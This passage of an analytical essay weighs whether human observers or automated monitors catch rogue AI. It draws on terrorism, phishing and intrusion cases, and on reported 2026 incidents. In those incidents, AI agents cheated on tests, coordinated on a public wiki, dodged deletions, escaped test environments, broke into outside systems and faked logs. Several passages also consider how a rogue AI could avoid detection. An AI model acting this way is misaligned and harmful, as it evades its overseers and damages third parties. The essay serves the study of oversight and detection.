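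Very few of these clues came from people noticing something odd in the street. Only ten plots came to light through reports of suspicious activity, and in only one of those had somebody seen a plotter watching a possible target. Far more often, somebody already knew about the plot. In 12 cases a member of the public reported a specific plan, and in another 12 the plotters tried to recruit someone who was an undercover agent or informant. Police discovered six more by chance while dealing with unrelated matters such as traffic stops. Linking names across databases led to a full investigation in three cases. Dahl (2011) examined 176 failed plots in *The Plots that Failed* and reached a similar conclusion. Most of them failed because the authorities obtained precise information about a particular plan, usually through local police and security work, rather than because an analyst connected faint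 clues.

Terrorist plots were easier to stop when they involved other people. Individuals acting alone carried out nearly 30% of their plots, whereas groups carried out 16%. A rogue AI that hires a driver or asks an employee for a password takes the same kind of risk as a group. If it works alone, it avoids the best source of warnings in the terrorism record, which is people who hear about the plan in advance.

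The public played a larger role in later findings by the research organisation RAND. Its researchers collected 640 attacks and plots from 1995 to 2020 that endangered, or would have endangered, at least four people in a public place. More than half were thwarted before anyone got hurt, according to an article by RAND's Doug Irving, republished by Giving Compass. The Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks* credits reports from the public with preventing almost two-thirds of the foiled plots. In one case, a woman called for help after discovering that her grandson had written about putting bombs under the bleachers at a school.

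The rise from 29% in the first study to almost two-thirds in the second does not mean that the public became twice as observant. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* explains that the sample includes many school plots, which classmates and relatives are well placed to hear about, and a disproportionate number of cases from 2016 to 2020. People who have information also often don't report it. Irving cites earlier research in which people were much more likely to talk to a potential shooter themselves, or to do nothing, than to call the authorities.

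Reports can also lead to no action, as some did in the AI incidents of 2026. Strom and colleagues found that there had been clues before seven of the 18 attacks that went ahead, and that the authorities appeared not to have fully followed up the clues in four of those cases. Before a Nigerian man tried to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, his father had told American officials about his extreme views, his disappearance and a possible trip to Yemen. Officials opened a file but did not add the son to the main terrorist screening list because the information was not specific enough.

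How successful observers appear depends heavily on which cases are counted. The researchers left out more than 135 attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, such as arson and vandalism, because the press had barely covered them and investigators gave them low priority. Nobody had foiled any of these attacks, and including them would lower the share of plots foiled from 79% to about 31%. A rogue AI that quietly rents some extra computing power is more like the vandals than the bombers, because hardly anyone looks for this and each act does little visible damage.

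### Fourteen thousand employees and a report button

Researchers running an experiment know who received what, so they can measure how many people saw something and kept quiet. Fraud and terrorism records don't show this. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, worked with a large company whose businesses included logistics, finance and transport. For 15 months, more than 14,000 employees received simulated phishing emails alongside their normal email. Phishing emails try to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. The company also gave over 21,000 staff a button for reporting suspicious emails.

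Individually, the employees did not perform well. About 32% clicked on at least one of the eight simulated emails, and 25% took a dangerous step such as entering a password. People who used computers frequently for varied work reported 22% of the simulated emails they received. Those who mainly used one specialised program reported only 7.6%, less than staff who rarely used a computer.

Employees did much better as a group, because only one person has to report a campaign for the company to act on it. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that a campaign reaching 100 employees would produce between 8 and 25 reports, with a high probability of at least one in the first five minutes. If reports arrive independently, that probability is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight. The probability of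 at least one report within half an hour is at least 94% in both cases.

The real phishing emails that staff reported are more informative than the simulated ones because the company's filter had missed them. In the last five months, staff reported real phishing 918 times. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 campaigns totalling 28,830 emails, so each report exposed about 31 emails on average. The company would lose most of this benefit if a rogue AI wrote a different forged invoice for every clerk.

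People's reports were right 68% of the time on average, but that figure appears to include the simulated emails. Of the 7,191 other emails they reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves 18% that were malicious. A second automatic filter sorted more than 90% of the reports, so the IT department handled only about one and a half emails a day.

That second filter also shows that the evidence employees noticed was usually in the email itself, and that software could recognise it once a person had drawn attention to it. Sometimes a recipient also has private information, such as knowing that she never ordered the parcel in question. But the employees mostly gave a second opinion on the same text, and a better filter could do much of that work. The experiment ended in October 2020, before language models could write a fluent, personal message to every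 employee. Both the attackers and the filters have improved since then.

Training the observers did not help. Half the participants saw a page of advice whenever they fell for a simulated email, and afterwards this half took more dangerous actions than the other half (2,730 against 2,155). In a questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe. Reading it was voluntary, so compulsory training might work better. Thanking people was more successful. Employees who heard that they had correctly reported a malicious email were more likely to report again. By contrast, police and intelligence staff interviewed by Strom and colleagues were frustrated that they rarely learned what became of the suspicions they passed up the chain.

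### A second phone, half a second and a book

In three well-documented cases, an observer caught a skilled adversary who had prepared carefully. These cases show what the observer knew that the adversary didn't, which totals of this kind leave out.

In November 2020 the cybersecurity company FireEye received an automatic alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, later told Congress that such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out, so this one could have been innocent. According to Security Management's *Spies in the Supply Chain*, the security team asked the employee whether the phone was his, and he said no. More than 100 staff then worked almost round the clock and traced the intrusion to a tampered update of network software from SolarWinds. Russian spies had used such updates, which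 had been going out since the spring, to breach nine American government agencies and roughly 100 companies, CyberScoop reports.

The private information was a fact about one man's phone. The intruders had his login details, but they could not control what he would say when a colleague asked him. The detection also depended on software, because nobody would have asked him without the alert. An AI defender could also have asked him and learned the same fact. The method of asking matters because if the team had sent a message to an account that the intruders controlled, the intruders could have replied that the new phone was his.

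The second catch was in xz, a free compression program that many Linux computers use. A contributor known as Jia Tan, whose real identity remains unknown, spent about two years doing useful work on it and became one of the people who ran the project. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a hidden backdoor that could have let its author into computers through SSH, the standard way of logging in to a remote machine. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in compressed files disguised as test data. The rest was only in the packages that people downloaded, so anyone who inspected the public source code would have seen nothing wrong.

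Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the xz backdoor by accident while measuring the performance of a test machine. He needed the machine to be otherwise idle, but login attempts were using a surprising amount of processor time, and a login that normally took about 0.3 seconds was taking 0.8. He also remembered odd errors he had seen a few weeks earlier from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both clues to xz and published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), about five weeks after the first malicious release and before most widely used versions of Linux had adopted it.

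Freund knew how that machine ought to behave, and he connected a delay and some errors that had seemed unrelated. But both were digital. A program that timed every login before and after each update could have caught the delay without human help, and an AI system reading the same logs might have connected it to the errors, but nobody happened to have assigned one to do so. The catch is good evidence for having many curious people in many places, but only weakly suggests that they know things AI cannot learn. It also depended heavily on luck. OSnews says the discovery happened "more or less by accident", and Freund might not have noticed a slightly more efficient backdoor.

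The third case is the closest to a rogue AI forging a message from the boss. In July 2024, as Bloomberg reported, an executive at Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They came from an unfamiliar number and mentioned a confidential acquisition. A phone call followed, in a voice that convincingly imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent. The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

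The executive became suspicious because of the caller's intonation and settled the doubt by asking about something private. Better voice cloning will remove flaws in intonation, and already has to a large extent, but it could not have supplied the title of the book. The impostors also could not have prepared for the question, because the executive made it up on the spot. But they were outsiders, and an AI agent with access to Vigna's mailbox could have answered correctly if he had recommended the book by email. The executive would then have had more reason to trust the caller than before asking.

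### Two adversaries who controlled what people saw

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran by taking over the industrial controllers that ran them. One version interfered with valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges, and a later one changed the speed of their rotors. During the valve attack, the worm replayed a recording of normal sensor readings, so the operators' screens looked normal.

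The operators were a few minutes' walk from the damage. By one outside estimate, the plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the turn of 2010, and international inspectors noticed unusually many machines leaving the halls. But this type of centrifuge was known to break easily, and a worn-out machine looks much like a sabotaged one. Ralph Langner, a control-systems specialist who analysed the worm, has pointed out that experienced staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protectors in the hall. Instead, a small antivirus company in Belarus found the worm in June 2010 while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting.

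Local observers therefore help only if they get some of their information from outside the systems an adversary controls. The staff at Natanz had noise, heat and broken parts as evidence, but they trusted their instruments, as staff in a well-run plant normally should. A warehouse worker who checks deliveries on a tablet that the purchasing agent updates is in the same position. If the tablet lists six pallets of servers as expected, the worker may stop wondering about them.

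In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee correctly suspected phishing. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, all of them were fakes made from existing footage. The employee stopped doubting and made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million ($25 million). The employee discovered the fraud only later, after checking with head office.

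Recognising the colleagues' faces and voices did not protect the Arup employee, because software could learn to imitate them from existing recordings. The call did more harm than good as a check, since it replaced a sound suspicion with false confidence. The Ferrari executive asked for something that was not in any public recording. The Arup employee could have done the same, or phoned the finance chief on a known number before paying. Phoning would have taken almost no effort, but people rarely demand proof of identity from someone they can see, especially when that person is senior to them and several colleagues are listening.

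All five cases are famous, so they are a poor guide to how often people succeed. If the FireEye employee had absent-mindedly said yes, or Freund had blamed the delay on his own settings, the attack might have stayed hidden for months or years. Presumably other people have made mistakes like these without anyone finding out. Even the two failures are known only because the damage eventually became visible.

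### One true report in 33,000

The terrorism record also contains many false alarms. The FBI's online tip line received more than 2.3 million tips between 2001 and 2010. According to Strom and colleagues, a unit of about 25 employees ran it, and at least two people looked at each tip. They also describe a search of more than 1.3 million emergency calls made in Washington over 20 months. More than 40,000 callers had reported a suspicious person or vehicle. Fewer than 200 of the calls looked as though they might be related to terrorism, and the researchers did not confirm that any of them were. According to a RAND paper, an average of 11 people a year were arrested for jihadist plots or carried out attacks in the 15 years after September 2001, or about 165 in total. Over the same period the authorities followed up hundreds of thousands of tips, more than 1,000 for each of those people.

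A company that asked its staff to look out for rogue AI would face the same problem. Imagine 10,000 observers, each of whom files a false report once in 1,000 days on average. In 1,000 days they file

10,000 × 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10,000 false reports

If one real incident occurs in that time and there is a 30% chance that somebody reports it, the expected number of true reports is 0.3. The expected share of reports that are true is then about 0.3 / 10,000.3, or one in 33,000.

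The assumed rate of one false report per observer every 1,000 days is plausible. In the phishing study, 21,000 employees reported 3,531 harmless emails in 15 months, or about one per employee every 2,700 days. If spam also counts as a false alarm, the rate was one every 1,600 days. Those employees had a clear idea of what phishing looks like, whereas few people know what a rogue AI looks like, so the assumed rate may be optimistic. The employees' reports were much more often right than reports of rogue AI would be, mostly because phishing is common, and observers cannot change how common real incidents are.

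One person could read all 10,000 reports, because over 1,000 days they come to only ten a day. But that reader would wait about nine years, on average, for a true report, after dismissing some 33,000 others, and very few people would still be reading carefully by then.

The company could try to send the reader fewer reports, either by having an AI system filter them first or by acting only when two people report the same site within a week. The table assumes that the filter discards 90% of false reports and 10% of true ones. For the second method, it assumes that the 10,000 observers work ten to a site at 1,000 sites, that they report independently, and that everyone who notices the real incident does so in the same week.

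| Method | False alarms in 1,000 days | Chance of catching the real incident | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read every report | 10,000 | 30% | 1 in 33,000 |
| AI filter first | 1,000 | 27% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Wait for a second report | about 330 | under 5% | 1 in 7,300 |

Waiting for a second report creates the least work for the person reading the reports, but it misses five-sixths of the incidents that a single report would have caught. Very few people know most private facts. Only the accounts assistant and the director knew about the quarrel with the IT supplier, so a rule requiring two independent witnesses would probably have let that invoice through.

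The filter looks much better, but it may lose far more than 10% of the reports that matter most. It can only judge a report against the company's records. When the assistant writes that the firm has stopped paying this supplier, the records show ten years of regular payments and no decision to end them, so the filter may well discard the report as a mistake. A filter built on the same kind of model as the AI defenders will also tend to miss what they miss. The phishing company could rely on its second filter because most of the evidence was in the emails.

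Private information is better suited to a different kind of check, which is to ask the person who would know. FireEye's alert was of a type that usually means nothing, and asking the employee settled it. One conversation with the director would settle the assistant's doubt about the invoice. If each question takes five minutes, ten reports a day take less than an hour. A rogue AI must not be able to answer for the person being asked, so the company should ask face to face, or at least on a line that its AI agents can't access.

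## Who noticed the misbehaving AI agents of 2026

Martin and Mercer thought in 2025 that few AI insiders had come to light because nobody was actively looking. People started looking in the summer of 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI alone had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI rated two of the latest four as critical, but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

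In several of the best-documented cases, a person or software detected evidence weeks before anyone worked out what it meant. The first person to understand the evidence was usually not the first observer, and the two often had different information.

### Spam on a German wiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. In the spring of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training began using it while they worked on timed research questions. They left one another answers on its pages, along with advice on cheating and getting round OpenAI's restrictions. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) dates the first of these posts to 24 May. On 2 June, nine days later, a volunteer moderator noticed the posts and started deleting them as spam.

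Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one by one but could not keep up. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, while the moderator removed about 100 pages a day. On 19 June one agent warned the others that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, and the agents started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ.

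Anyone who looks after a nearly dead website knows how little normally happens on it. That local knowledge helped the moderator spot the agents early, when they had made only a small fraction of their edits. But a flood of links from strangers looks like spam, and people usually just delete spam. The agents could see from the deletions that somebody was removing their pages, and in what order, but the deletions told nothing to anyone who could have stopped the agents.

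The account names were a visible clue. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half of them suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can pick such a name, and a moderator in early June had little reason to think that a leading AI company's agents were loose on an old hobby site. Even a moderator who did suspect it would have had to work out whom to tell.

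Outsiders identified the agents. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, searched the open web for stray agents. According to Willison, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write on. Its suggestions included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the software that DseWiki appears to use was second on its list.

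In late August, about 12 weeks after first noticing the posts, the moderator found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. The edits came faster than people could have made them and dealt with the sort of technical problems that AI companies set in tests. Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

Von Arx and Byrd knew far less about the wiki than its moderator did, and everything they used was public. Their advantage was that they already suspected AI agents of posting on other people's websites. The AI model helped them decide where to look, but only after they thought to ask it.

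After they published their findings on 4 September, other people knew what to look for. Within a week, volunteers in an online group called Swarmchasers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were small and unconfirmed, and the volunteers could usually read the agents' posts but not tell who was running the agents. In a letter (2026), Senator Blumenthal's office put the total at nearly 20,000 messages on public websites and asked how OpenAI had failed to notice them.

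### When OpenAI learned of the wiki

The moderator noticed the activity on 2 June, without knowing what it was, although The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* states that nobody noticed it until late August. Someone at OpenAI had probably noticed it before then too. SiliconANGLE reports that visits from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared in the wiki's logs on 21 June, that they looked like a person browsing the site, and that the editing stopped the next day.

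Seetharaman and Satter, citing two people familiar with the matter, wrote on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". That sounds later than June, but the dates can both be right if a few staff dealt with the agents in June and the news didn't reach senior officials until July or August.

The logs are strong circumstantial evidence that OpenAI knew by 21 June, but they don't prove it. The training run might have ended on 22 June anyway. A last burst of edits came on 1 and 2 July, so if OpenAI did shut the agents down, it missed some or started others. OpenAI has not said when it found out (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The date matters legally because the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most serious. The European Commission confirmed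 receiving a report about the wiki but would not say when.

OpenAI has explained why it kept quiet. It considered the episode similar to others it had already disclosed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and it said in a statement published by SiliconANGLE that it had historically treated misalignment as a research question. It denied a claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. Even if staff understood the activity in June, that did not help the moderator, who was still deleting pages by hand in July.

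### Three alerts at OpenAI

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems in search of material that would help them pass. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, which describes several earlier occasions when its staff or software saw that something was wrong:

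- **Around 26 May** an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised inside a store of software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **On 27 June** a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
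- **On 5 July** a second alert followed after the agents' heavy traffic had crashed the package store. Responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July.
- **On 19 July** a third alert led to the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents with Hugging Face. By then the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, was over.

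Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has pressed OpenAI about these warnings, objecting in a letter from his office that the company let its evaluations continue after both early alerts. His objection is right about June but a little harsh about July, when the evaluations stopped briefly for repairs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the agents broke out again, undetected, two days after the clean-up.

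Software detected the agents three times, but people were slow to understand the first two alerts. The responders on 27 June had found the message board and knew that the agents were using it to move through the network. Yet OpenAI acknowledges that during the July repairs, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or why it mattered, although a team had seen it in use about six weeks earlier. Redwood Research, which examined the incident with the nonprofit METR, reports that about 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files by the time reviewers came in.

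The staff's knowledge of their workplace may even have misled them. They knew that the scanning came from a test of hacking ability, in which agents are supposed to scan networks. That explanation was correct but incomplete, and it probably made the alert look less serious than the same traffic from the payroll system would have. The staff at Natanz had a similar problem, because their centrifuges were known to break.

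It is hard to tell how much an earlier response would have achieved. Stopping one test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents that escaped in July were in other runs and found a different weakness. Acting on what the team saw in May seems more likely to have helped, because the research model mainly responsible for the attack had trained while the message board and the internet connection were open, and its agents later rebuilt the board in a new form. OpenAI accepts that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

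### Two companies compare notes

Hugging Face's AI-based security system detected the break-in by linking several alerts together, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The system uses language models to tell real alerts from false ones. The company then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this analysis, but their safety rules blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Several AI defenders had become unavailable at once for the same reason. If a firm has no alternative ready, this is as serious as several defenders missing the same attack.

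By 16 July Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used or who was running them. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that the break-in might have affected its own data. It was only after the alert on 19 July that OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins because an attacker had taken them, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

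Of the incidents of 2026, this conversation comes closest to the accounts assistant walking down the corridor to ask the director. Each company had facts the other lacked, and neither had identified the attacker from its own records. But those facts were all in computer files, so an AI defender with access to both companies' systems could have matched them in seconds. The only obstacle was that companies are sensibly reluctant to let each other's software read their security logs.

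### Intrusions that the targets missed

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems, mostly because it misjudged whether they were part of the exercise. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

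Software did react to one of these incidents. Claude had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. They could recognise a harmful package without knowing that an AI had made it. By then, 15 real systems had run the package, including a security company's scanner that installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude used login details stolen from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

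The Australian government also learned about an intrusion from the company responsible. On 18 June an OpenAI agent accessed a portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing its agents' past activity. It reported the intrusion to a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after discovering it. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A report sent to a public inbox depends on whoever sorts the messages, and that person may be no better placed than a wiki moderator to recognise the work of an AI agent.

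On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which filtered it out as spam. The filter kept the tip from wasting police time, but it also discarded the evidence that an AI agent had sent the police a false tip. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 7 October, 81 days later, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

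Some misbehaving agents have no effect that their targets can notice. Using data it had come across on the open web, the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had attempted a simple hack on the website of the US Department of Education's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce also found agents using other federal and state websites in ways the sites' owners had not intended. It could not clearly trace some of this activity to OpenAI.

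In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an AI agent offered malicious code to a software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. The institute made its disclosure about its agents on 4 August, according to Representative Casar's office. Maintainers normally review code from strangers before accepting it, and they can refuse bad code without working out who or what wrote it. By contrast, DseWiki published every edit first, so its moderator could only remove bad ones afterwards.

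### Where the weeks went

The table gives dates for five of these incidents. The last column shows the time from the start of the misbehaviour to when somebody understood it.

| Incident | First to see something | First to understand it | Information used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki, from 24 May | Volunteer moderator, 2 June | OpenAI staff, probably by 21 June; outside researchers, late August | Public edits and server logs | About 4 weeks for OpenAI, 13 for outsiders |
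| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring, by 16 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face together, 20 July | Security logs and matching login details | 9 days |
| Claude's three break-ins, from April | PyPI's security systems, in one case | Anthropic, 24 July | Transcripts of test runs | Up to 16 weeks |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI's review, August | OpenAI's review, August | Records of agents' activity | 6 to 11 weeks |
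| False police tip, 18 July | The police site's spam filter | Anthropic, by 7 October | Records of Claude's activity | Up to 12 weeks |

The time in the Hugging Face row is short because it is counted from the break-in. Counted from the first unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff saw, around 26 May, it is eight weeks.

If the wiki's moderator had seen the first post the minute it appeared, it would have saved only nine days out of about 13 weeks. If the moderator had instead recognised the posts on 2 June for what they were and reached someone at OpenAI who took the message seriously, the company could have stopped the agents two weeks before they made most of their 15,000 edits.

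For that to happen, the moderator would have needed to have heard that AI agents might behave this way, and in early June hardly anyone outside the AI companies had. The volunteers' finds in September suggest that a news story can spread this awareness quickly. The moderator would also have needed someone to tell. A company could provide a public contact address for such reports, but it would have to find the few good ones among thousands of mistaken ones. If it instead published a list of its agents' accounts and network addresses, site owners could check for themselves.

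A team at OpenAI saw the message board in May, but the company's leaders were still unaware of it in July. In September, OpenAI began introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Such a process helps only if staff think that what they have seen is worth reporting, and on 27 June the on-call staff knew about the message board but judged that the test could go on.

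### People compared with monitors

The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* argues that manual audits and outside researchers found the breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic and that automated detection found none, but its evidence does not support so broad a claim. Security software raised all three of OpenAI's alerts, an AI-assisted system detected the intrusion at Hugging Face, and PyPI's systems removed Claude's package. Anthropic's review cannot have been entirely manual, because Anthropic found all three incidents within two days, and reading 141,006 transcripts at one minute each would take about 2,350 hours.

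The claim is closer to true for the wiki, where no automated system is known to have caught the agents. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what led its staff to the site on 21 June, and it could have been an automated alert.

Automated review can cover far more records than any group of people could. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic later scanned 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July, and reported four incidents in total. But a review finds only the kind of thing it is designed to find. The false police tip was five days old when Anthropic began its first review, but it was not among the three incidents that review found in Anthropic's hacking tests.

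OpenAI has made a more direct comparison, reporting that its monitor found every case its staff had raised, and more. If so, the staff caught nothing that the monitor missed, and the joint miss rate was no lower than the monitor's own. The strength of this evidence depends on how many cases the staff had raised. If there were ten and the monitor caught them all, its true catch rate on such cases could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. With 100 cases, the lower limit would be 97%.

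Even 100 cases would provide little evidence about private information, because staff who work with an agent mostly object to something it wrote or did in front of them, which the monitor can read too. The comparison also leaves out anything both the staff and the monitor missed.

People outside AI companies also notice many incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 incidents related to scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. By comparison, METR's catalogue of incidents has 44. Reports grew 4.9-fold over the six months, though some of the growth may reflect more people using agents or posting about them. The figures don't measure how often AI systems misbehave, because people tend to share only the conversations they find odd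 or funny.

Users know what they wanted, which monitors often don't. If an agent deletes a folder, that may be a disaster or exactly what the user intended, and the user may never have written down which. But users usually react soon afterwards. OpenAI has described a method in which AI models infer from users' reactions in conversations that a model did something wrong, even when the users had not realised it.

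In that arrangement, the person supplies the evidence and the AI interprets it. This would suit someone like the wiki moderator, whose nightly page deletions were a clear signal but who drew no conclusion about AI. But the signal has to reach the AI, as it does when a user types "why did you do that?" but not when a user sighs and closes the laptop.

### Agents that hardly hid

The wiki agents were easy to find once someone looked. They made thousands of edits in plain English on a public website, often under names that mentioned OpenAI. If the moderator had a one-in-1,000 chance of noticing each edit, they would almost certainly notice at least one of 15,000 edits, but they would have only about a 5% chance of noticing any from an agent that made 50. A rogue AI that wanted to stay hidden would also write about German programming instead of American construction wages, which would make each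 edit harder to notice.

Some agents tried to hide what they were doing. The wiki agents shared advice on masking their behaviour. According to Representative Casar's office, investigators of the Hugging Face incident found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs. None of the agents alerted a human. But they hid in order to pass tests, and they did not spend months building up a believable identity, as Jia Tan did before putting a backdoor into xz. They also don't seem to have studied who might be watching, though they noticed that someone was deleting their pages.

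The incidents were not a fair test of the AI defenders either. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without many of the safeguards it puts on released models, to measure the models' full ability. It says its product safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, and Anthropic says much the same about its own incidents. If they are right, the long delays happened more because monitors were switched off than because monitors failed. The incidents would then be little evidence of how often a working AI defender misses a threat, or of whether people would catch what it missed.

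Nearly all the evidence in these incidents was in digital records, from wiki edits to server logs. Nobody caught an agent through something they had seen in a warehouse, heard in a car park or known about a colleague. That counts against the idea that such knowledge already protects people from rogue AI, though it is also what one would expect when the misbehaviour happens entirely inside computers.

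As with undiscovered frauds, nobody knows how many other agents made a few small changes, left ordinary-looking logs and then stopped.

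## Whether AI can learn what people cannot say or have not shared

The incidents of 2026 hardly tested whether AI can learn what people know, but research has tested this more directly. An AI system can try to learn a skill by studying what skilled people do, which threatens the payroll clerk's advantage in spotting a made-up timesheet. It can also try to work out a particular fact from its traces, which threatens the accounts assistant's advantage in knowing what the director said in the car park.

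### Guidance from experts' replies

The economists who expect AI to absorb workplace knowledge assume that it can learn skills nobody has put into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk et al., 2026) tested this assumption on mathematics tutoring. The study used 700 real conversations between tutors and young pupils, each ending with a pupil's mistake, along with a novice tutor's reply to each mistake and the reply an expert teacher would have given. It also used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had drawn up by interviewing four expert tutors about how they choose a reply.

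Cho and colleagues showed 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to infer how the experts thought. It produced a list of eight steps, including praising the pupil's effort before correcting anything. GPT-4o then used different guides to respond to pupils' mistakes in 122 conversations it had not seen, and scored the replies out of ten for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the eight steps scored 0.25 points higher than replies based on the interview guide, and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. A guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations did no better than the interview guide.

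A second experiment gave the guides to people. Each of 456 adults who had never tutored mathematics replied to five mistakes, and the researchers measured how far their scores for usefulness and caring fell below the experts'.

| Guidance the novices received | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing conversations | 0.48 |
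| Steps GPT-4o drew from conversations, limited to three | 0.46 |
| Steps GPT-4o drew from conversations, with no limit | −0.09 |

The best guide closed the gap, and its 0.52-point lead over the interview guide was statistically significant. But about four-fifths of that lead came from higher scores for caring, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60% of the replies written with the best guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try". GPT-4o also did about as well overall with generic teaching tips from two university websites as with the eight steps, although the eight steps led to more useful replies.

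Language models did most of the scoring. Experienced tutors who rated a sample of the replies ranked them in a similar order to the models overall (correlation 0.71), but agreed with them less about usefulness (0.54). The main results held up with newer Claude models, but Claude 3 Haiku, an older and weaker model, gained nothing from its own guides.

Cho and colleagues see the result as support for Polanyi's view that experts know more than they can tell. A simpler explanation for part of it is that the interviews may have produced a guide that was hard to use. An expert tutor can easily say "praise the effort first", and the guide does mention encouragement, as one of about ten possible strategies. In Collins's terms, the missing advice looks more like relational knowledge, which people could pass on but haven't, than like something the tutors could not express.

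Either way, the experiment weakens the case for relying on the payroll clerk, because a model from 2024 needed only a few hundred examples and no explanation from the experts. A firm with ten years of timesheets, and a record of which ones the clerk queried, has far more examples. The clerk's task is harder than the tutors' in one respect, because made-up timesheets are rare while tutors often see mistakes. The experts in the study also had no private information, since they read the same few lines of conversation as the model.

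### Laboratory knowledge with and without a laboratory

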